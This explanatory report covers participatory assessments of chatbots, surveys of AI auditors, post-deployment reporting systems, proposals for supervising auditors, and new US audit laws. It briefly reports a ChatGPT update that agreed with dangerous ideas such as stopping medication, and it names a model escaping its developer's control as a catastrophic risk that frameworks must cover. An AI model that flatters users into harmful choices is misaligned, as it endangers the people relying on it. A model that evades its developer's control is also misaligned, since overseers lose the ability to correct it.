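The South African non-profit Kwanele, now called Gender Rights in Tech, supports survivors of gender-based violence. Its staff couldn't offer everyone individual help, especially at night, so Kwanele developed a chatbot called Zuzi, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. People can use it to find out how to get legal help, seek a prosecution or apply for a protection order.

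Between November 2023 and February 2024, AIMLab worked with Kwanele, the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Texas at Austin to assess Zuzi. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) lists 27 participants, including six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, two police officers, and seven AI researchers and students. They attended two workshops of two hours each.

In the first workshop, participants wrote a story about "T", a character who experiences violence and turns to the chatbot, Zuzi. They worked out what T might ask, what a good answer would be, and what could go wrong if Zuzi gave a different one. In the second, they tried Zuzi and invented characters and questions that might expose problems. The fictional characters let survivors use what they knew without having to tell their own stories.

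A conventional test could have checked whether Zuzi's legal answers were correct, but the participants also considered where the survivor's phone would be and who else might pick it up. An abuser could read the conversation, delete it, or notice that the survivor was using her phone more than usual. Zuzi told users not to share personal details, but then asked for their location to recommend services. One participant felt judged by questions that resembled a police interrogation. Participants found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, because many survivors have no such person or depend financially on the abuser.

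Other complaints were closer to what a technical audit might find. Zuzi sometimes repeated itself, missed local slang and confused the legal rules of different regions. Some participants doubted that AI suited such a sensitive job, while others found its tone comforting, "like an older sister with legal knowledge".

Kwanele promised modest changes, such as more readable answers and better definitions of abuse and consent. It also agreed to review how Zuzi handles regional questions, and discussed asking for less location data. But it mainly wanted feedback that would improve the model's performance, and it made no formal changes during the assessment. The case report doesn't record which promises Kwanele later kept. Zuzi is now part of the organisation's Grit app, according to the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*.

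### A wellness company: a chatbot that reads tarot cards

The third pilot concerned Zenith, a chatbot that offers tarot readings, astrology, relationship advice and help with stress. Its developer also runs services that connect customers with psychics and life coaches, and belongs to a private equity firm. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) doesn't name the developer.

AIMLab recruited 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco, most of them media studies students, because Zenith was aimed at people their age. They tested it in two online workshops. In the first, a facilitator shared a screen and typed in questions the students suggested. In the second, the students tried additional chatbot characters alone or in small groups, looking for weaknesses.

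The students asked whether Zenith would lead people to rely on AI instead of friends or professionals, and whether the company might sell their conversations. They worried that a hopeful tarot reading could give someone false optimism, and that the chatbot had weak safeguards for users who mentioned self-harm or abuse. Many also said they were more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger, which makes the questions about data more pressing.

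An audit could measure how Zenith responds to a message about self-harm. Dependence is much harder to test in advance, because it develops over weeks of use and each answer may look harmless.

The company treated the workshops mostly as free user testing. It kept working on the chatbot's personalities and planned to let users unlock new ones over time to encourage them to come back, which could make dependence worse. The case report describes no safeguard added in response to the students' concerns.

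Zenith's product manager still found the exercise useful. Colleagues had already discussed many of the risks and brushed them aside, and the assessment gave the manager professional documentation to use as "leverage in internal discussions". This helped the manager argue for caution but gave the students no influence of their own.

### Why outside pressure matters

Data & Society's *Our Pilots* concludes from the three pilots that findings have influence when there is outside pressure, such as news coverage or a legal requirement, and that otherwise an assessment may become symbolic. The pilots fit this conclusion, since the only organisation that clearly changed its plans was also the only one on a newspaper's front page. But the organisations differed in other ways. San José's leaders answer to voters, and its privacy office had sought residents' views before the story appeared. Kwanele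 had limited capacity to make changes, and the wellness company was under pressure to launch quickly.

Data & Society also says that participants raised risks that technical audits alone would miss. That claim is convincing for risks such as an abuser reading a survivor's phone, which depend on circumstances outside the software. But the pilots didn't include a technical audit of the same systems, so they can't show how much the findings of the two approaches would overlap.

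Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and hold more sessions in public. San José's staff told them that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the *Guardian* article. Young and Kneese also suggest working with journalists and campaigners, though they recognise that this could make organisations less willing to give assessors access.

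### What guidance recommends and what developers do

The pilots involved organisations that had agreed to consult people. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice with usual commercial practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the UN, government bodies and campaign groups, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

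The documents give five main reasons for involving people from outside the development team. After the survey, the researchers judged how well current practice served each one.

| Reason for involving outsiders | Organisations that give it, out of 29 | How well current practice serves it |
|---|---|---|
| To share decision-making power with affected people | 26 | Very little |
| To understand the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Moderately, but for a narrow range of people |
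| To anticipate risks | 22 | Moderately, but for a narrow range of people |
| To increase public understanding and trust | 16 | Very little |
| To allow public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | A little, mainly for legal compliance |

Public scrutiny includes audits by members of the public or campaign groups, and ways for people to report problems after release.

When developers involve outsiders, they mostly choose people who affect sales. In the survey, 58% had involved typical users and 23% had involved experts in the field where the system would operate. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Another group is people who are affected by a system but don't use it themselves, such as job applicants whose CVs are ranked by a recruiter's tool. 11% had involved such people, although 32% said their system affected them.

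Of the 130 respondents, about five (4%) had involved the public, while about 36 (28%) knew their system affected the public. Even if all five were among those 36, roughly six in seven of the 36 had not involved the public. Kallina and colleagues found no significant link between expecting a system to affect a group and involving that group. But with only about five respondents who had involved the public, the survey could easily have missed a real link.

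The most common ways of involving outsiders were testing a prototype (42%) and testing whether a product was easy to use (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most of this work happened towards the end of development. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its future users or other affected people. Managers or business clients usually set the purpose, and only three interviewees had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

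### The commercial reasons

Respondents involved people mainly to make a product that customers would want. The most common motives were understanding people's needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and making the product easier to use (48%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give affected people influence over the system. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who on average ranked them second among their reasons.

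Eight of the ten interviewees said that what outsiders tell a company may conflict with its commercial interests, and seven said it may conflict with what managers or colleagues already believe. One described pressure to "get the answers that we want". This interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about harm to the company's reputation and would "do a bit" if bad press affected its numbers. San José also acted after bad press, but a private company may have less reason to fear it if few people know the product exists.

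The researchers recruited these participants online, mostly through a paid research platform. The sample was predominantly male and based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who care about the subject. Kallina and colleagues reasonably suggest that practice elsewhere could be even weaker.

They want the law to require an impact assessment at the start of a project that explains how the developer and affected communities agreed on the system's purpose. This would address the late timing and give companies a commercial reason to consult people they now ignore. But a bare duty to "consult" would be as easy to satisfy as the DNA standard's "consider", since one meeting about a decision already made might be enough.

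### How pooled reports can reveal a harm

Even a good early consultation will miss some problems. Many more people encounter the system after release, and they can report what happens to them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues for permanent systems that collect such reports about a particular AI product, look for patterns, and specify in advance which kinds of pattern will lead to action.

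Suppose a CV-ranking tool marks down people who have taken a career break. A rejected applicant can't prove this, because she doesn't know how the tool scored anyone else and it may have rejected her for another reason. But suppose 10% of all applicants have had a career break, and 100 applicants report unfair treatment. If the tool treated everyone alike and everyone were equally likely to report, about ten of the reports would come from people with career breaks. If 40 do, at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong.

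People with career breaks may be more willing to complain, but they would have to be six times as likely to report as other applicants for that alone to produce 40 of the 100 reports. The pattern still wouldn't prove that the tool was biased, since these applicants might differ in other ways. It would be a good reason to test the tool with matched pairs of CVs.

Dai and several co-authors developed a statistical method for this problem in 2025. It assumes a limit on how much reporting rates could plausibly differ between groups, then checks reports as they arrive while controlling the risk of a false alarm. If the limit is too low, the method could mistake a group's greater willingness to complain for greater harm.

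### What people have tried

The best precedent comes from medicine, where the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. One case of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine could be a coincidence, but doctors noticed several. Researchers who later analysed the VAERS reports found that the problem appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start could have identified this group sooner.

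The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also takes complaints from the public, but passes each one to the company involved, which has to respond. This can help the person who complained, but it focuses on individual cases. Academics have found wider problems by analysing the complaints in the bureau's database together.

Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their full definition. Several projects come close:

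- In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share, and people who didn't speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led it to change its algorithm.
- A project called FairFare pooled drivers' data to estimate pay on ride-hailing apps. Drivers used the figures to organise, and Dai and colleagues say the project had a direct effect on legislation.
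- A hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes notes of medical appointments. Researchers grouped the comments by topic and found kinds of error that might endanger patients. The hospital doesn't own the tool, but it can warn its staff and press the supplier for repairs.

Social media can do the same job informally. In April 2025 users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT agree with dangerous ideas, including stopping medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week after the complaints began. The problem affected almost everyone and was easy to demonstrate in a funny or alarming post. Accounts of people who developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT also reached national magazines, but drew a less decisive response. These cases were harder to fix because OpenAI couldn't simply restore an earlier version. Dai and colleagues suspect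 that telling the stories one person at a time also made them easier to treat as exceptions.

Reporting systems have the same trade-off between inside knowledge and independence as audits. A developer that runs one can repair the product but can also ignore the reports. A charity or regulator can publish the reports but may not know when the developer has changed the product. Charities also run out of money. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a well-regarded browser extension that no longer exists.

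### Objections and replies

Cost is the most practical objection to public participation. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, who described participation as expensive and scattered across separate teams. AIMLab's toolkit involves two 90-minute sessions with each community organisation, along with interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the organisation. Data & Society's *Get the Toolkit* includes ready-made slides, scripts and consent forms, some in Spanish, which should save staff time.

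The sessions cost little compared with building a system that nobody wants, but arranging them can take months. According to Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024), almost all the lab's pilots took far longer than expected. Some staff at partner organisations lost their jobs partway through, and one product changed dramatically 20 minutes before the first workshop. Young and Kneese argue that a slower timetable is valuable because it gives staff time to reconsider. This argument is good for a system that looks for homeless people, but weak for a low-risk tool such as New York City's 311 app.

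Critics can also point out that a few dozen volunteers don't represent the public. Kwanele found its participants through its own community and held both workshops in English. Children and rural survivors outside its network didn't take part, even though many of the test questions involved children in crisis. In the Zenith pilot, nobody consulted the company's psychics, whose work the chatbot might replace.

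The sample an organisation needs depends on what it wants to learn. One survivor pointing out that abusers read their victims' phones is enough to justify an on-screen warning. But 27 people can't show how common a problem is or which of two problems should get funding. Pooled reports provide a larger sample, but not necessarily a fairer one. Data-Smart City Solutions notes that service requests in San José show where residents report problems, which may not be everywhere they occur. Reporting systems also attract people who want to manipulate the results.

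Larger groups can share the same blind spots. In Alexander, Li and colleagues' *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), 500 US adults compared cases where AI characters with different backgrounds made different choices in the same situation, and picked the cases that most needed review. Some participants spotted stereotypes in settings that auditors seldom examine, such as a fishing tournament where Native American characters seemed less sociable than Hispanic ones. But when female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an alarm when they met a stranger, one participant objected to the stereotype and another thought it realistic. Asking the public is a good way to find problems to investigate, but an organisation shouldn't dismiss a possible harm just because most participants found it normal.

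Another objection is that consultation without power may improve the organisation's image more than it helps the people consulted. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of participation, with manipulation at the bottom, consultation in the middle and citizen control at the top. All three pilots were closest to consultation, because participants could advise but the organisation decided. Groves and colleagues found that participation at AI companies likewise gave the public no power over decisions, and their interviewees worried about exploiting those who took part. AIMLab's team asked whether it risked "inadvertently rubber stamping harmful systems", and it refuses to certify that a system is safe.

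The lab's best reply is that advice can strengthen the position of people inside an organisation who already have doubts. Some of its partners said the lab's presence allowed them to refuse or slow down a project. But this works only if the organisation has such people and its managers listen to them. An organisation could make the arrangement fairer by stating beforehand which decisions are still open, including whether to cancel the project, and by publishing a reply to each major concern. Participants would still lack a veto, but they could see which of their concerns the organisation had rejected and why.

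Confidentiality is harder to resolve because both companies and participants may have good reasons to want it. A company may refuse to show an unfinished product to outsiders who could describe it to competitors or journalists. Groves and colleagues also found that companies had no incentive to be open about participation. Survivors of violence may not speak freely if their words could reach an abuser, and a report about a chatbot may include a very private conversation.

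Young and Kneese suggest combining public sessions with separate ones for the people most at risk, and the toolkit recommends publishing the finished assessment. A reporting system could similarly publish totals and keep individual accounts private, if the groups are large enough to hide who is in them. Keeping the company anonymous has a bigger drawback. Readers of the Zenith report can't tell which company ignored the students' concerns, so the report can't create the outside pressure that Data & Society considers necessary.

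## Who should supervise auditors: practitioners' views and proposals

Members of the public can point out harms that professionals miss, but they can rarely tell whether an auditor did a careful job. Practitioners mostly agree that auditors need common standards, but disagree about who should write them and who should judge the auditors.

### What the field wanted in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists 438 people at 189 organisations who carried out AI audits or closely related work. The researchers sent a survey to every organisation, received 152 replies and interviewed ten leading figures. New York City hadn't yet begun enforcing its hiring law, so the study records what respondents wanted when compulsory AI audits were still mostly proposals.

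The study makes six recommendations, which had very different levels of support:

| Recommendation | Support in the survey |
|---|---|
| Require audits by law | 95% in favour (53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all AI systems); ranked first of 13 priorities |
| Tell people when an automated system makes decisions about them | Ranked second |
| Set up a standard way to report harm | Ranked third |
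| Require publication of audit results | 82% in favour (42% for full results, 39% for key figures only) |
| Involve the people most at risk in audits | 19 of 46 auditors called this critical |
| Evaluate auditors and consider accrediting them | Accreditation ranked in the bottom three; 75 respondents put it last |

Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an AI audit, although the study in places presents the 95% support for compulsory audits and the 82% support for publication as the views of auditors. If everyone answered, about eight people didn't support compulsory audits, so at least about 86% of the auditors did. About 27 people didn't support publication, so support among the auditors could have been as low as about half.

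A respondent could have supported accreditation but considered other things more urgent. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend considering accreditation because many auditors doubted that their peers were rigorous. They also warn that it could become a rubber stamp, or exclude journalists and community groups that are well placed to expose harm.

Auditors complained most about their lack of power. Of the 43 who answered, 28 said auditees wouldn't commit to fixing problems by a set date. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that were never made.

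Auditors also published little. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Cathy O'Neil, chief executive of the audit firm ORCAA, said she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". A legal duty to publish would help, because clients could no longer go to a more discreet competitor.

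But publishing an audit doesn't make the auditor independent. The hiring company pymetrics let outside researchers publish an audit of its software in full, then marketed the audit as a "third-party audit". Other academics objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the audit and that several of its employees were co-authors.

Everyone whom more than one respondent named as "best in class" had published at least one audit. They may have been named partly because publishing made them better known. Those named also included Buolamwini and Raji, who helped run the survey.

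### Shared skills, disputed standards

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts between November 2024 and February 2025, when several laws already required AI audits. The interviewees agreed that auditing requires technical skill (especially in statistics and data science), an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They thought one person was unlikely to have all three in depth, so they preferred teams of specialists.

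For the CV-ranking tool, a lawyer could identify which groups the law protects, and a statistician could turn that into a test. A colleague with risk management experience might spot a conflict of interest. They also have to understand each other, because a statistician who misreads the lawyer's advice could test for the wrong thing, even if the test itself is done correctly.

The interviewees agreed most strongly on the need for common standards. With a clear standard, auditors know what to look for, companies know what evidence to supply, and buyers can compare products audited in the same way. An external standard also helps auditors show that a finding isn't just their opinion.

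But many thought existing standards narrowed the work or required too little. One said a company could satisfy parts of the ISO 42001 management standard "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". An auditor who follows such a standard might confirm that a company has completed an impact assessment without judging its quality. Others criticised New York City's hiring law because it prescribes one measure of bias and leaves out accuracy.

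Some interviewees were willing to start with imperfect standards to help the field develop. Others feared that weak standards would reduce audits to a formality and discredit the profession. The 2022 survey had found a similar division, with 47% wanting the law to define exactly what an audit involves and 53% preferring that it provide only standards and guidelines.

Interviewees did not agree on who should write the standards. Participants from several organisations suggested their own organisation, and many did the same when asked who should certify auditors. Either role would give an organisation influence over its competitors and possibly new income, so these answers are weak evidence about who would do the job best.

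### Certificates for people, accreditation for firms

Certification recognises a person's competence, usually after training and an exam. Accreditation, usually granted by an official body, recognises an organisation's competence to carry out audits. For example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits medical laboratories.

People also call products "certified", which can cause confusion. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market. A customer could easily assume that a product examined by certified auditors had itself passed a test.

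The firm BABL AI and the non-profit ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors. Nearly all the interviewees thought that some form of certification or accreditation would be useful, but they also described several problems:

- Clients may not know which certificates mean anything. One interviewee said that some "just look nice".
- Experienced auditors already have a reputation and may not bother. A certificate could then become a sign that someone is new to the work.
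- Skills go out of date. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models.
- An auditor with a general certificate might feel qualified to approve a medical or financial system and miss a danger that a specialist would notice.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates that people can add as they specialise. Privacy professionals already do this, for instance by taking an extra qualification in healthcare. Certificates could also expire, as they do for toxicologists, who must recertify every five years.

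Research on other professions suggests that entry requirements alone won't achieve much. *Outsider Oversight* reviews this research and cites several studies which found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality. The evidence for training is stronger. Better-trained teams of supply-chain auditors found significantly more violations. In another study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

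These findings support checking auditors' work after they qualify. Two of the interviewees also wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people or firms that break professional rules, which would require someone to review the audits.

### What happened in financial auditing

The main proposals for supervising AI auditors all borrow from accountancy. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets rules for firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can withdraw their credentials. The act also requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over to a colleague periodically.

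Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audit quality. One study in *Outsider Oversight* found that they did so by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Another found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it couldn't. That comparison is less convincing, because the uninspected auditors mostly had foreign clients and may have differed in other ways. Evidence on changing the lead partner is mixed, since a new partner brings a fresh perspective but knows less about the client.

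Congress let audited companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had already existed for several years by then, so its supervision evidently didn't remove auditors' incentive to please their clients.

Some of the best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Studies of vehicle inspections show that car owners who can choose their inspector go to lenient ones, and stricter inspectors lose business.

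Accountancy also has agreed standards, which AI auditing largely lacks. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets rules for companies' accounts, including what counts as a debt. Auditors checking whether a chatbot is safe often have to decide for themselves what counts as safe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulation contains few substantive safety standards to audit AI companies against.

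### Three designs for a supervising body

Raji also worked on *Outsider Oversight*, which proposes an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. The board would decide what audits must cover and discipline auditors who break the rules. It could also vet auditors before they get access to a company's systems and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or an accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay. Law firms, journalists and public interest groups could qualify as auditors alongside academics.

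A national system for reporting incidents would help regulators decide what to audit. If many rejected applicants reported the same CV-ranking tool, the regulator could invite auditors to bid to audit it, or offer a reward to anyone who demonstrated a fault. The auditor's report would go into a national registry, which would release a summary to the public or to people it had vetted. A later audit would check whether the developer had fixed the tool.

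In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad roads to city hotlines, so the proposal calls for adjusting the figures and seeking reports from minorities. It also calls for public disclosure of the AI systems in use.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on keeping standards up to date. ChatGPT, for instance, went from handling only text to handling images too in less than a year, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have missed much of what it did. The paper proposes a permanent AI Audit Standards Board of developers, auditors, regulators, ethicists and members of the public. The board would write standards for AI systems in general, for the companies that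 build them, and for particular uses such as medicine. If employers began using AI agents to interview applicants, it could tell auditors how to examine the interviews without waiting for a new law.

The board would rely on principles rather than rules as far as possible. A rule might require a company to run a particular safety test even after researchers had found a better one, whereas a principle of openness would let the company use the better test and explain why. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report faults that a company fixes during the audit, because a company that hands over an unsafe system and expects the auditor to find the problems has shown that its own checks are poor.

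They are less clear about the board's powers. They leave for later negotiation how it would be funded and governed and whether it should accredit auditors. They write in one passage that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to lawmakers, but in another they want standard-setters to define tests that a model must pass before its developer can continue work on it or release it. A board that could stop a release would need far more legal authority and far better protection from lobbying than one that publishes advice. The comparison with FASB doesn't resolve this, because FASB writes rules for companies' accounts, while other bodies supervise auditors.

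Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan for enforcement, though it covers only developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. Government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than government does to compete for experts. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or refer them for prosecution or other enforcement after serious violations. It could check an audit by giving another auditor the same access and seeing whether they reached the same conclusion.

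Passing the necessary laws could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of audits, at least every three months. If AI companies provided most of the money, however, these reports could have the same conflict of interest as the audits. Several of the people behind the plan work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain work from the plan but would also face inspection.

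| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays the auditor | Who sees the results | Who can punish a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial auditing | The audited company | Investors can read audit reports; the PCAOB keeps some criticisms of audit firms private | The PCAOB and other regulators, with fines or bans |
| Audit oversight board | A regulator or accrediting body appoints, or a central fund pays | Regulators, plus the public or vetted applicants through a registry of summaries | The board |
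| AI Audit Standards Board | Undecided | Undecided, though auditors would have to report faults already fixed | Nobody, unless the board also accredits auditors |
| "Auditor of auditors" for frontier AI | Undecided; companies and philanthropists pay now | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary | The new body, with fines or loss of accreditation |

The oversight board is the only one of the three designed to take the choice of auditor or the payment away from the audited company. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, with progress by the end of 2026. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about which would suit frontier AI. Until the payment question is settled, their proposed supervisor would have the same weakness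 as the PCAOB, because audited companies would still pay their auditors.

Deciding what to keep secret is harder. The PCAOB doesn't publish certain defects if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. This encourages repairs, but investors who relied on the firm during that time don't find out about the defects. Manheim and colleagues would allow AI companies less secrecy of this kind, with auditors reporting faults even after they are fixed. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary of the audit if the auditor confirms that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about what to leave out. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, which makes the threat of inspection more important.

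The proposals could also be combined, with the standards board writing the methods and an oversight board enforcing them. The main conflict is with practitioners' views in 2022, when 73% preferred several specialised agencies to one central regulator of AI audits. They reasoned that an auditor of medical AI needs to know medicine. A central body could set rules about payment and conflicts of interest, and leave medical or financial questions to the agencies that already understand them.

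### Capture, timing, staff and cost

Companies could capture any of these bodies, gaining control of the organization meant to supervise them. Large audit firms might do the same. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act were so complicated that the four biggest accounting firms had largely taken over the market.

Brundage and colleagues suggest filling many of the board's seats with people from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments would appoint and remove members, and its funding would come from varied sources. These are sensible protections, but outsiders may still depend on the industry to explain the technology. Manheim and colleagues want developers to help set standards, partly because companies take rules more seriously when they helped write them. They admit that their board wouldn't solve the problem of capture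 by itself.

Another objection is that it is too early for standards. Groves and colleagues warn that common measures of performance and risk are often only weakly related to how systems behave in practice, yet many emerging standards already specify which measures to use. A supervisor enforcing such standards could punish auditors for departing from a bad test. Broad principles reduce that danger, but they make it easier for companies to look for an auditor who will interpret them favorably.

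Evidence from accounting on detailed rules is mixed. In Belgium, a move towards more rule-based audit standards reduced errors and made auditors more independent. Other research found that very detailed standards encouraged auditors to follow checklists and neglect their own judgment. A supervisor could begin with rules that don't depend on choosing the right test. For example, it could ban auditors from selling consultancy to their clients before anyone agrees on how to measure deception in an AI model.

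There may also be too few auditors to supervise. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Accountancy rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Under a 10% limit, an audit firm would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it.

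The plan would relax some rules to keep scarce experts available. The lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the audited company, but other team members could if they disclosed them. A recent employee of an AI company could do a narrow technical job but couldn't lead the audit. Academics and graduate students could train as auditors, and people without accreditation could take limited roles. These exceptions are reasonable while the field is small, though a supervisor would need to check that the lead auditor wasn't just signing off on other people's work.

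Auditors may also avoid the riskiest systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that either the developer or the auditor remains liable for any harm within the audit's scope. Otherwise a developer could use an audit to escape responsibility.

The shortage may not extend to the rest of the market. Groves and colleagues cite evidence that demand for third-party AI assurance has lagged behind supply, so an auditor of hiring tools may have more trouble finding customers than staff. Compulsory audits would create customers. One interviewee suggested requiring annual audits from 2027, to give the industry a couple of years to prepare.

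Small companies would find compulsory audits hardest to afford. US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's financial reporting requirements, according to a study cited in *Outsider Oversight*. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year, but 22% for one that earns $10 million. A small company would probably spend less than the average, but still a larger share of its revenue than a large one. Small audit firms could also struggle to afford accreditation if they need a lawyer, a statistician and a risk specialist to get it.

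Limiting compulsory audits to high-stakes systems, as 53% of respondents wanted in 2022, would spare many small companies. Groves and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise audits for those still covered. An industry levy based on revenue could also spread the cost. At 0.1%, the smaller company in the example would pay $10,000 a year and the larger one $1 million, whether or not they were audited. But companies with harmless products would help pay for audits of their riskier competitors.

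## Audits required by law: frontier AI developers and online platforms

Most plans for supervising AI auditors are still proposals, but some legislators have begun to require audits or regulate auditors. In 2026 Illinois ordered yearly audits of the largest developers of frontier AI, California passed two laws on AI auditors, and Virginia commissioned a study. None of these laws has produced an audit yet. Audits of the largest online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) have been published since 2024, and they are some of the best evidence of what the American laws might achieve.

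### Illinois: a yearly audit against the developer's own plan

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes its audit duty on developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained an equally powerful model with investors' money would be exempt until its revenue passed $500 million.

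From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The act calls the auditor a "third party", but this is a second-party audit because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether an auditor could also sell consulting to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

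The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published and followed a "frontier AI framework", which is its plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of models inside the company, and the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous.

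The developer sets those thresholds. If its framework bars the release of any model that scores above 80% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and the developer releases one that scored 85%, the auditor should report a violation. If the framework had set the limit at 95%, the same release would have complied, and the act does not require the auditor to judge whether 95% was safe.

The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer may make the auditor read these materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct tests of the models, so an auditor may have to negotiate for either.

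The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the act, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits.

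The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act exempts any full reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected it to obtain some. Developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, which would at least preserve it for a lawsuit.

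Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the rules on audits and frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. A developer that departs from its own framework violates the act, which gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks. The act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

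### California and Virginia: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

All four laws have completed the legislative process, but they do very different things:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Auditors who apply for a state designation | Auditors who check the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI | No developer or auditor |
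| What the auditor may see | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No new right of access | No new right of access | No new right of access |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for designation | The auditor's registration details | No audit results; the study goes to legislators |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral for prosecution or other enforcement | None |
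| Legal status and dates | Signed in July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed on 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Became law on 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Approved on 8 April 2026; study due by 1 November 2026 |

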